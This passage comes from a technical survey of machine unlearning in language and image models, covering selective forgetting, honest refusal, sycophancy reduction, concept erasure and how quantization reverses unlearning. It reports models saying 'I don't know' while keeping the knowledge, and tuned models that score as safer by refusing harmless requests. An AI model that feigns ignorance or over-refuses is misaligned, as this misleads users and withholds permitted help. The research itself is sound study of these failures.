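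### Choosing which words to forget

Gradient ascent and NPO train against the whole of a private answer, though most of its words are not private. In "Hina Ameen was born in Karachi", only the last word needs to be forgotten. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) first divides each answer to be forgotten into unwanted words and general words. Either GPT-4 marks the unwanted words, or each word in turn is hidden from a small language model, DistilBERT, and labelled general if DistilBERT can predict it from the rest of the sentence.

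The second way takes fewer resources but will make mistakes in both directions, because a small model can guess some private facts from context and will fail to guess many harmless words. Zhou and colleagues note that exempting only function words such as "the" and "is" would still help preserve utility.

When the model had to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, ordinary NPO reduced its utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74%, to about 0.20. The loss on the general words rose even though the training did not target them. Zhou and colleagues therefore made two further changes.

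The first is a preservation loss, which is ordinary training on the general words in the answers to be forgotten. Utility fell much more slowly with this loss added.

The second replaces NPO's loss, which training can also lower by raising the logits of other tokens. The new loss depends only on how far the logits of the unwanted words have fallen below the original's, averaged over those words:

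$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{changed}})\big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

In the earlier model with outputs A, B and C, lowering only A's logit by 3 changes the probabilities from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to about (0.012, 0.617, 0.370). The ratio between B and C stays the same, as in the closest solution. A real network can't change one logit alone, because all its logits come from the same activations, but the loss doesn't reward changing the others.

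With both changes, the model forgot roughly as well as it did under NPO and kept most of its utility. Its KL divergence from the original model was also lower on both the forget and retain sets. The method works best for names, dates and places. Identifying the hazardous words in a virology paper is much harder, since the danger may lie in how ordinary facts fit together.

### What the model should say instead

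Changing a model as little as possible can favour a false answer over "I don't know". If the removal condition forbids only "Karachi", the model closest to the original will usually answer "Lahore" with confidence, because that was the original's next most likely answer. A model that answers "I don't know" is further from the original on this question.

Gu and colleagues count this as a failure. By their definition, an honest model keeps its abilities and its honesty on retained subjects, admits ignorance on forgotten ones, and continues to do so when asked again. They count plausible substitutes for forgotten facts as dishonest because users can't recognise them. In one example, they ask about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of cardiovascular risks. The RMU model invented a description of the drug, and the NPO model repeated meaningless tokens. The invented description could seriously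 mislead a patient, while the repeated tokens are at least obviously broken.

A model trained to say "I don't know" may still know the answer. When Gu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way, it refused 15% of WMDP biology questions in open form, but its accuracy on the same questions only fell from 71.1% to 70.7%. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training towards "I don't know" gave some of the lowest forgetting scores on TOFU. If the model still has the knowledge, "I don't know" is false, whereas "I can't help with that" would be true either way.

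Gu and colleagues tested whether refusals last by asking the model biology questions from the WMDP benchmark and, after each refusal, asking whether it was really sure it didn't know. The figures are for Zephyr-7B.

| Model | Refused the first time | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

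RMU removed the model's ability to answer, but the model almost never said that it couldn't. Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, addresses this with a small change to RMU's loss. They ask the RMU model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and average its activations just before it replies. This average replaces the random direction $cu$ as the target for hazardous text. The additional training takes about six minutes on two GPUs, and the model still scored 30.6% on WMDP biology and 57.6% on MMLU.

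ReVa had almost no effect when RMU was not applied first. Biology accuracy stayed near 65% and the refusal rate near 2%. ReVa also weakens over repeated questioning, with the refusal rate falling from 64% to 25% over five rounds of rephrased questions.

A developer can also use the removal condition to prevent invented answers. For Hina Ameen, the forbidden set could include every specific birthplace while still permitting "I don't know". This doesn't suit a developer who wants the model to resemble a retrained one, since a model trained without data about the author might well guess a city. It may also reveal the removal if the model answers "I don't know" only about the people whose information was removed.

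### Habits such as sycophancy

Some unwanted behaviours are habits that can appear on any subject. A sycophantic model, for example, agrees with a user's stated belief even when it is false. Nobody can list every answer this affects. But unlike a removed fact, a sycophantic answer often has a ready replacement, because the original model may answer the same question correctly when the user expresses no opinion. A developer can use that answer as the target for when the user does express one.

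In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten unwanted behaviours, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they changed had two to seven billion parameters. Each proposed method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and couldn't use answers from a stronger model.

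Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method gets zero overall if its score on any one benchmark does not improve.

They also restricted what the agents could do in the sycophancy experiments on Qwen3.5-2B, and the results show how much a link to the original model helped.

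| Training the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitating answers in public datasets | 6.0% |
| Imitating answers from any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term to a frozen copy of the original | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

The KL term could have helped by pulling the model's answers under pressure towards those the frozen copy gave without pressure, or by holding the model close to the copy on ordinary prompts. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the second. Each condition was also run only once. Still, adding the term gave a fourfold improvement, which is much larger than the difference between the two kinds of data.

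The best unrestricted method was similar to Wang and colleagues' distillation. It made a less sycophantic teacher by pushing the original model's activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy, then trained the model to match that teacher. This still left nearly three quarters of the measured gap.

Other habits were easier to reduce. The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap in Gemma-2-2B. Part of the training data consisted of pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true statement or a false one. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue normally from the true one. Training on false statements alone could have taught it to contradict everything.

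The top methods improved on the original for all ten behaviours on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Using varied tests during the search seems to have been important. When agents worked against only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model is processing), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but scored 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. It had removed the behaviour only in the form used in the first benchmark.

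### Checking the other abilities

Chen and colleagues tested every method on 300 MMLU questions, 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's interval.

This check rules out a collapse in accuracy but can miss a substantial loss. If a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the intervals before and after a change stop overlapping only when the score drops by about 14 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the smallest drop their check would catch is roughly 11 to 13 points.

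Among the ten selected methods, MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight and GSM8K scores for seven, although one method lost ten points on GSM8K. IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single fall was large enough to fail the check, but together they are unlikely to be just noise. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand tries. The true odds are somewhat less extreme because several methods started from the same original model.

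The agents also found that a model can look safer by refusing more. In a larger experiment, they tried to reduce ten unwanted behaviours at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and Chen and colleagues added a check for refusals of harmless requests. The highest-scoring version, which the search would have selected without this check, closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy and related behaviour but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed closed only 16.7%. Of the 73 versions that failed any check, 69 refused too much.

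### What utility scores miss

MMLU is the most common measure of utility in this work, partly because it is easy to run. Usually, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. The model never has to write a sentence, so it can get a reasonable score even after losing the ability to write one.

Gu and colleagues found that these can differ widely. They also measured how often a model followed instructions and how many general-knowledge questions it answered correctly in its own words. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

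| Model | MMLU | Instructions followed | Correct written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.5 | 99.0% | 1,591 |
| After RMU | 57.5 | 98.4% | 1,597 |
| After training to say "I don't know" | 57.5 | 26.6% | 1,502 |
| After NPO | 43.7 | 0% | 53 |
| Second model, original | 63.8 | 100% | 1,720 |
| After SimNPO | 55.8 | 0.8% | 39 |

SimNPO lowered the second model's MMLU score by eight points, but this understated the damage, because the model could hardly answer a question any more. Training Zephyr to say "I don't know" lowered its MMLU score by only about one point, yet the model stopped following most instructions. RMU did well on all three measures.

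RMU can damage knowledge of subjects close to the ones it removes. Li and colleagues found that it preserved scores in college biology and computer science, but sharply lowered those in virology and computer security. This is hard to see in the overall MMLU average, which covers 57 subjects. If all of them counted equally, losing 30 points in each of two subjects would lower the average by about one point, which is the entire drop that Li and colleagues measured on Zephyr.

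A low score on WMDP's hazardous questions doesn't show that a model has lost only hazardous knowledge, since a model that has lost all of virology will also fail them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports the same problem in its own tests, where low WMDP accuracy was not enough to show selective forgetting.

Li and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the retain set, Wikitext, which gives RMU little information about how hazardous virology differs from ordinary virology. They therefore published their unused biology and computing texts for others to try. They also point out that removing knowledge of cyberattacks can harm defenders as much as attackers. In such cases, they suggest giving most users the changed model and approved virologists and security professionals the original.

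## Removing concepts and particular pictures from image models

A prompt affects a diffusion model's picture only through the noise that the network predicts at each step. Concept erasure therefore means changing that prediction when a user prompts for the unwanted concept. The replacement prediction determines what the model generates instead and how far it moves from the original model.

### Pushing the prediction away from the concept

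Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which many later methods use as a baseline. It needs the name of the concept but no pictures. To erase "horse", training repeats these steps:

1. The model in training starts to generate a picture for the prompt "horse" and stops partway, at a noisy picture $x_t$.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in $x_t$ twice, once with the prompt "horse" and once with an empty prompt.
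3. The difference between these predictions is what the word "horse" contributes. The program multiplies it by a strength $\eta$ and subtracts it from the empty-prompt prediction:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\big]$$

4. The model in training takes a step towards making this prediction when the prompt is "horse".

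Here $c$ is the prompt and $\theta^*$ is the original weights. Suppose each prediction is just two numbers, and the frozen model gives $(0.6, 0.4)$ for "horse" and $(0.2, 0.5)$ for the empty prompt. The word then contributes $(0.4, -0.1)$, and with $\eta=1$ the target is $(-0.2, 0.6)$.

ESD's target distribution is the ratio formula $q^{1+\eta}/q_u^{\,\eta}$, where $q$ is the unprompted model and $q_u$ is the model prompted with "horse". Like the formula, ESD can therefore change the model far more than is needed to remove horses.

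The developer also chooses which weights to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network, and ESD-u trains the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it mainly from pictures whose prompts named him, while ESD-u also removed aspects of it from pictures in other artists' styles. They used ESD-u to erase nudity, because many prompts produce nude pictures without mentioning nudity.

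On 4,703 such test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and ESD-u reduced this to 134. For version 2.0, Stable Diffusion's developers had instead filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. Training that version took 150,000 GPU-hours, and it still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts on the same prompts.

Objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one object erased, and ran a classifier on 500 pictures of each object from each model. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the object named in the prompt.

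| Erased object | Erased object, before and after | Other nine objects, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% → 54.2% | 78.7% → 71.6% |
| Parachute | 98.0% → 23.8% | 76.0% → 65.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% → 10.4% | 77.4% → 51.5% |
| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% → 12.6% | 78.2% → 63.2% |

The model meant to stop drawing churches mostly just drew them without crosses. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that ESD preserved other objects well but did not stop the model from drawing churches. Removing the French horn worked almost perfectly, but it reduced accuracy on the other nine objects by a third.

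The strength $\eta$ controls this trade-off. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths and then tested the models on pictures of ordinary objects.

| $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Drop in accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 removed only nine more percentage points of the nudity but made the damage to unrelated objects nearly five times as large.

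These tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it is less clear how well ESD works on newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), which deals with offensive text inside generated pictures, argues that ESD is fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because the model's noise schedule adapts to the input, while ESD needs a predictable denoising path. But ESD's formula should still apply. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a direction of movement from noise to picture, and for a given noisy picture this direction differs from the score only by a fixed scaling and shift, so combining the prompted and unprompted predictions in ESD's proportions means the same thing as before. A more practical obstacle is that Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and picture together in shared attention layers, so it has no separate cross-attention layers for ESD-x to train.

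### Redirecting the prediction to an anchor concept

ESD leaves open what the model will draw instead of a horse. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, have the developer choose an anchor concept, which should be similar to the unwanted concept or include it. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, the anchor can be "cat". Their method, concept ablation, works as follows:

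1. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts containing the word "cat", and the original model makes 1,000 pictures from them.
2. The program makes a second version of each prompt, with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat".
3. It adds noise to one of the pictures, and the model predicts this noise under both versions of the prompt.
4. Training moves the "Grumpy Cat" prediction towards the "cat" prediction, which it treats as fixed.

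Kumari and colleagues train the model to minimise the KL divergence between the distribution of pictures the original draws for "cat" and the distribution the changed model draws for "Grumpy Cat", averaged over the original's cat pictures. To save memory, they take both predictions from the model being trained, so the meaning of "cat" could drift. They counter this with ordinary training on the cat pictures. The process takes about five minutes per concept.

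They had first tried gradient ascent, raising the model's loss on the unwanted pictures while penalising distance from the original weights. Despite the penalty, with longer training the model began to produce noise, and its pictures of closely related concepts got worse.

The two methods differ more in practice than in their training targets, because image programs usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt through classifier-free guidance. The program takes the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, multiplies it by a number such as 7.5, and adds the result to the unprompted prediction. To continue the two-number example, suppose the original model predicts $(0.4, 0.5)$ for "animal", the empty-prompt prediction never changes, and each method reaches its target exactly.

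| Prediction for the prompt "horse" | Before guidance | After guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | (0.6, 0.4) | (3.2, −0.25) |
| Concept ablation, anchor "animal" | (0.4, 0.5) | (1.7, 0.5) |
| Same as the empty prompt | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| ESD, $\eta=1$ | (−0.2, 0.6) | (−2.8, 1.25) |

After ESD, guidance pushes the picture away from horses as strongly as it used to push towards them. The method therefore relies on the assumption that whatever the network draws as the opposite of a horse is harmless. Concept ablation instead requires someone to name a sensible replacement.

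If such a replacement exists, it keeps the model much closer to the original on the affected prompt. Suppose that when asked for Grumpy Cat, the original model draws that cat 95% of the time, some other cat 4.9% of the time and something else 0.1% of the time. The closest distribution without Grumpy Cat keeps the other two outcomes in the same proportion and is 3.00 nats from the original in reverse KL. Always drawing some other cat is 3.02 nats away, so the anchor "cat" is nearly as close as possible. A model that responds as if the prompt were empty might draw a cat 1% of the time and would be 6.8 nats away.

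The choice of anchor seems not to matter much. "British Shorthair Cat" and "Felidae", the scientific name of the cat family, both worked as anchors for removing Grumpy Cat. A bigger limitation is that the method changes only how the model responds to certain words. After Kumari and colleagues ablated Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his picture, and they had to remove that prompt separately. A variant that averages over pictures of the unwanted concept, and so approximates the KL divergence in the other direction, also removed famous paintings. It did slightly better on styles but worse on particular characters.

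### Removing "horse" from "cowboy"

Khalafi and colleagues tested their constrained methods on a harder case, in which the unwanted concept tends to appear in pictures worth keeping. A model asked for a cowboy often draws a horse too, and they wanted to remove the horse while staying close to the model's other cowboy pictures.

The experiment used a small, distilled version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained only low-rank adapters on its cross-attention layers. The removal condition limited the average likelihood of "horse" that the original model assigns to the changed model's pictures. The original model estimates this likelihood by comparing how well it predicts the noise in a picture with and without the prompt "horse". The limits ranged from 70% to 95% of the starting value. The baseline used ESD's ratio formula as its target, with 12 fixed multipliers.

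They measured the damage by the KL divergence from the original model's cowboy pictures and by the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). Like FID, KID compares two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. For KID, they collected 1,000 of the original model's cowboy pictures that showed little sign of a horse.

Khalafi and colleagues found that, at strong levels of removal, their method stayed closer to the original on both KL and KID. The KL result isn't very surprising, because the comparison plots KL against horse likelihood, and their method minimises KL for a given horse likelihood, while the ratio formula is optimal for a different condition. The KID result is better evidence, because neither method optimises it. But training sometimes diverged, and they plotted only the runs that converged, so the comparison doesn't show how reliable the method is.

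A second experiment removed several concepts at once. In one example, the model should still draw "a photo of a dog" but avoid golden retrievers, German shepherds and brown dogs. The method gave each unwanted concept its own multiplier, while the baseline used the same multiplier for all of them. Khalafi and colleagues judged removal by the unwanted concept that remained closest to the model's pictures, so a method could not score well by removing only the easy concepts. For the same worst-case removal, separate multipliers gave a smaller KL divergence from the original model. The result was similar when measured with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches text.

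In this second experiment, the program only combined the original model's predictions under several prompts and adjusted the multipliers. It did not need to train a network, because the ratio formula already gives the ideal distribution for any set of multipliers. The result supports unequal multipliers but does not show how much a network would lose in learning to imitate the combination.

### Removing particular pictures

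Sometimes the unwanted output is a single training picture that the model has memorised. Kumari and colleagues removed eight such pictures from Stable Diffusion, including a film poster and a portrait of a tiger. Before the removal, the model produced a near-copy 60.1% of the time on average when prompted with a picture's caption.

The obvious anchor for a memorised picture is the other pictures the model can draw that suit its caption. Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each caption, kept the versions that produced the memorised picture least often, generated 1,000 pictures from them and threw out any remaining copies. They then trained the model to give pictures like these for the original caption, which cut the rate of near-copies to 0.3%. This is close to deleting the unwanted output and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, since the model now draws roughly what it would have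 drawn if it had not produced the copy.

An unconditional model, which takes no prompt, has no caption to redirect. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) works directly with the training loss instead. Suppose a model has $n$ training pictures, of which $k$ should go. The average loss over the pictures to keep is

$$\frac{n}{n-k}\,\mathcal L_{\text{all}}-\frac{k}{n-k}\,\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}$$

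where $\mathcal L_{\text{all}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}$ are average losses over all the pictures and over the ones to forget. Minimising this is just ordinary training on the remaining pictures, and a model that already fits its data well will forget very slowly that way. The method therefore multiplies the second term by $1+s$. Each forgotten picture then has a net weight of $-s/(n-k)$, while each retained one has $1/(n-k)$. Any positive $s$ thus adds gradient ascent on the forgotten pictures, with the risk of collapse that this brings.

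The method is called SISS, for subtracted importance sampled scores. Computing the two losses would normally take two runs of the network, one on a noisy version of an ordinary picture and one on a noisy version of a picture to be forgotten. SISS instead uses a single noisy picture, made from the picture to be forgotten with probability $\lambda$ and from the ordinary one otherwise. *Adaptive-lambda Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores in Machine Unlearning for DDPMs and VAEs* (2025) compares this choice to tossing a coin. SISS then weights each loss by how likely the noisy picture was to come from the picture that loss is for.

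Without the extra factor, the average gradient is the same for every $\lambda$, but training behaves very differently depending on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$, the noisy pictures almost never look as if they came from the picture to be forgotten, so the second loss gets hardly any weight and the model trains on the other pictures. At $\lambda=1$, the second loss dominates and the method acts like plain gradient ascent. The paper uses $\lambda=0.5$, which combines the two and keeps both weights at or below 2.

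EraseDiff is another common baseline. *ReTrack* (2025) explains that EraseDiff was designed for concepts but also works on particular pictures. It trains the model's predictions on the forgotten pictures towards pure noise. Khalafi and colleagues count it among the bilevel methods, which solve one optimisation problem inside another and often need a lot of computation. *PIU* (2026), which adapts SISS to remove people's identities from a face generator, reports that SISS beat EraseDiff on the benchmarks in the SISS paper.

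Khalafi and colleagues used SISS, without the importance sampling, as the baseline for removing three faces from a model trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. Their own version gives each face a separate multiplier. To measure removal, they partly covered each face with noise, had the model restore it, and scored the result with SSCD, a network for detecting copied images. A score near 1 means the model recovered the face almost exactly, and they judged by eye that about 0.3 meant complete removal. They used KID to measure how much the model's other faces changed.

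When the highest SSCD score among the three faces was the same, separate multipliers gave a lower KID than equal multipliers. The equal multipliers removed the easier faces more strongly than necessary.

Khalafi and colleagues picked the three faces at random from the training set and did not show that the model had ever produced any of them unprompted. The SSCD test measures whether the model can restore a face from a partly noisy copy, which is easier than generating it from scratch. This makes the test a strict one for removal, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on pictures that a model reproduces unprompted.

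### How much the other pictures change

Average quality scores can hide large changes in individual pictures. In *All but One*, Hong, Lee and Woo (2024) compared pictures made from the same seed before and after erasing nudity. They generated 1,000 pictures of random objects with each model and used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures, to measure how much of the original's spatial structure remained.

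| Model | Nudity score | SSIM with the original's pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 1 | 13.59 |
| ESD | 0.04 | 0.231 | 14.27 |
| SDD | 0.05 | 0.309 | 14.11 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.66 | 0.476 | 13.78 |
| Concept ablation | 0.45 | 0.657 | 13.68 |
| Hong and colleagues' method | 0.33 | 0.762 | 13.19 |

SDD (safe self-distillation) trains the model to treat the unwanted prompt like an empty one. Forget-Me-Not reduces the network's attention to the unwanted word.

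ESD's FID is only 0.7 worse than the original model's, yet its pictures of unrelated objects keep little of their original structure. Some of this change may be harmless, but Hong and colleagues also show examples in which pictures from ESD and SDD no longer matched the meaning of the prompt, and they found that the problem was worst with short prompts.

Their own method splits the prediction for a prompt into the empty-prompt prediction and the prompt's contribution. It trains only the contribution, moving it towards that of a replacement concept. It separately penalises any change in the empty-prompt prediction, because every guided picture starts from that prediction and a change would affect all prompts.

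None of the methods removed nearly all the nudity while leaving the other pictures mostly unchanged. Hong and colleagues' method beat concept ablation on both counts but only halved the nudity score, whereas ESD nearly eliminated it. Strengthening the penalty on the empty-prompt prediction kept the pictures more stable but weakened the erasure, and a strong enough penalty prevented it. The method also did badly on painting styles, either erasing most of them together or hardly erasing the intended one.

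Erasing a concept is especially likely to degrade closely related ones. Kumari and colleagues found that removing Van Gogh's style sometimes made Monet's slightly worse, and erasing Brad Pitt with Selective Amnesia similarly affected celebrities who resembled him. *CRCE* (2025) attributes part of the problem to ESD's training target, which covers the unwanted concept but not how related concepts should behave.

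### Whether to protect a list of concepts

A natural remedy is to list related concepts and train the model to keep drawing them as before. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue against relying on this method, which they call compensation, because a developer can list only a tiny part of what an image model can draw. Everything off the list stays damaged, possibly without anyone noticing. They would rather make the edit precise enough to need no compensation.

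MiM-MU measures how much a picture $x$ has to do with a concept $y$ by how much more probable the picture becomes when the prompt names the concept, $\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)$, which the paper calls mutual information. The difference between the original model's noise predictions with and without the prompt gives an estimate of this quantity. A changed model has lost the concept if, when prompted for it, the model generates only pictures for which the quantity is zero.

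Many distributions meet this condition, and Cheng and colleagues choose the one they identify as closest to the original, which is what the original draws for an empty prompt. Training therefore minimises

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\big\|^2$$

on noisy pictures of the unwanted concept. This is ESD's target with $\eta=0$, which removes the concept's contribution without pushing the model any further. ESD's own results on nudity suggest that a smaller push does less damage.

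This target is not always close to the original on the affected prompt itself. In the Grumpy Cat example, the empty prompt was 6.8 nats from the original, while the anchor "cat" was only 3.02 nats away. The difference comes from the removal condition, since Cheng and colleagues want nothing related to the concept to remain, and an ordinary cat is still related to Grumpy Cat.

SDD has almost the same target as MiM-MU but takes the empty-prompt prediction from the model being trained instead of the frozen original, so the target drifts as training continues. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, SDD's accuracy on other concepts dropped rapidly during long training, while MiM-MU's settled at a high level. Because the two methods are otherwise so similar, this is good evidence for tying training to the frozen original.

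They tested MiM-MU on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark in which every picture shows one of 20 objects in one of 50 painting styles. The table shows how often, in percent, each method erased the unwanted concept and how often other concepts still appeared correctly. Only the first four of the seven methods have an explicit term for preserving other concepts.

| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
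|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 61 | 96 | 93 | 47 | 90 | 82 | 54.2 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 98 | 60 | 48 | 94 | 39 | 35 | 182.0 |
| EraseDiff | 92 | 74 | 99 | 87 | 94 | 48 | 81.4 |
| SalUn | 86 | 90 | 95 | 87 | 96 | 100 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 99 | 81 | 94 | 92 | 56 | 44 | 65.6 |
| SDD | 84 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 80 | 86 | 70.4 |
| MiM-MU | 80 | 94 | 93 | 81 | 91 | 97 | 49.1 |

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, changes only the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept and retrains the model on data for the other concepts. It has the highest average accuracy of all the methods compared, 92.8% against 89.4% for MiM-MU, and it erased more. These figures don't support the view that explicit protection fails. MiM-MU does better on picture quality, with the best FID.

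The evidence against SalUn comes from concepts outside the benchmark. Cheng and colleagues used both models to generate everyday scenes from 10,000 captions in COCO, a large collection of photographs. The original model's FID (lower is better) was 37.3. It rose to 49.7 after SalUn and fell to 34.4 after MiM-MU. Cheng and colleagues suggest that MiM-MU repaired some of the damage from the model's earlier fine-tuning on stylised pictures. That may be welcome, but MiM-MU still changed how the model draws scenes unrelated to the erased concept.

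They also tried to erase individual dog breeds, flower species and bird species. SalUn trained on the closest relatives of the erased class, but not on more distant ones.

| Dataset | Method | Erased | Close relatives kept | Others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | SalUn | 95.8% | 35.8% | 65.6% |
| Dogs | MiM-MU | 100% | 37.5% | 70.0% |
| Flowers | SalUn | 66.7% | 44.2% | 67.8% |
| Flowers | MiM-MU | 100% | 43.3% | 68.5% |
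| Birds | SalUn | 91.7% | 78.3% | 68.3% |
| Birds | MiM-MU | 95.8% | 47.5% | 67.4% |

For birds, protecting the relatives made a large difference. For dogs and flowers it seems to have helped little, because MiM-MU kept about as many relatives without protecting them. The differences among more distant classes are small in all three datasets, which is weaker support for Cheng and colleagues than the COCO result. They acknowledge that their method needs improvement when concepts overlap, and suggest separating what is unique to a concept from what it shares with others.

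These comparisons can't settle the dispute, because SalUn and MiM-MU differ in much more than whether they protect a list. A cleaner test would compare MiM-MU with and without extra training on the relatives. Its design allows this, and a developer who knows which relatives matter has good reason to try it. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) also builds explicit preservation into the erasure, and reports erasing artists' styles while maintaining the quality of the remaining concepts.

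### One erasure after another

A developer who has to honour removal requests will receive them over time. Cheng and colleagues erased six painting styles one after another and measured the effects after each removal.

| Styles erased so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiM-MU: other concepts kept | 90.9% | 86.6% | 80.6% | 77.3% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| SalUn: other concepts kept | 85.4% | 80.3% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
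| MiM-MU: first style still erased | 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn: first style still erased | 84% | 79% | 78% | 65% | 67% | 64% |

MiM-MU did better throughout, and the styles it had erased stayed erased. With SalUn, the first style began to return as other styles were erased. But damage still accumulated despite MiM-MU's precise edits. MiM-MU lost 23 percentage points between the first request and the sixth, nearly as many as SalUn's 25. Each edit may change the model only a little while moving it further from the original.

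Erasing the same six styles together did less harm. MiM-MU kept 81.1% of the other concepts, compared with 67.5% after six separate erasures, and removed the unwanted styles 98.3% of the time. SalUn kept 98.7% of the other concepts but removed the unwanted styles only 10.8% of the time, so it had hardly changed the model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the gradients for different styles partly cancelled out when SalUn chose which weights to change. Kumari and colleagues also combined the training sets for four characters or four artists and removed them in one run, without reducing accuracy on related concepts.

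This is a reason to return to the original model after each new request and erase the whole list again, although training takes longer as the list grows. The list can also become too long to erase at once, as when Unified Concept Editing ruined general picture quality by erasing 500 artists together.

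## Whether a model that stays close can be turned back

The main objection to changing a model as little as possible is that a small change may be easy to reverse. The argument has three steps:

1. A method that keeps the deviation small also keeps the weights near the original ones.
2. Weights near the original ones still hold the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove.
3. A small later change to the weights can therefore bring the behaviour back.

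After removing a behaviour, developers routinely compress the model to run it more cheaply or fine-tune it for new tasks. A developer who keeps the weights private can test the model again after each change. Once the weights are public, anyone can change them, so the objection matters most for published models.

### How far unlearning moves the weights

A model's outputs can stay close to the original's even when its weights don't, as in the network with swapped hidden units. In practice, nearly every unlearning method starts from the original weights and takes very small steps. In their work on quantization, Zhang and colleagues point out that the MUSE and TOFU benchmarks use learning rates (which set the training step size) of at most 0.00001. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003.

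*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far four common methods moved the weights of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The straight-line distances ranged from 0.57 to 0.88. Spread evenly over a billion weights, a distance of 0.88 changes each one by about 0.00003.

Of these methods, plain gradient ascent moved the weights furthest, and it does nothing to keep them close to the original. It cut the model's utility to 0.20, compared with 0.60 for a retrained model, yet moved the weights by only 0.88. This suggests that the weights stay close mainly because training starts from the original weights and takes small steps. The objection is right about common methods, whether or not they try to stay close to the original.

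### What rounding brings back

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory. A simple version rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$. For $N$ bits, the step depends on the largest weight in the group:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

In an illustration from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight in a group is 200. Real weights are much smaller, but only the proportions matter. Suppose unlearning raises another weight in the group from 10 to 12. At 4 bits the rounding step is 25, so both values round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is about 1.56, so 10 becomes 9.4 and 12 becomes 12.5, and the change remains. If most weights behave like this one at 4 bits, the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original.

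Zhang and colleagues tested this on models that had to forget the *Harry Potter* novels. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

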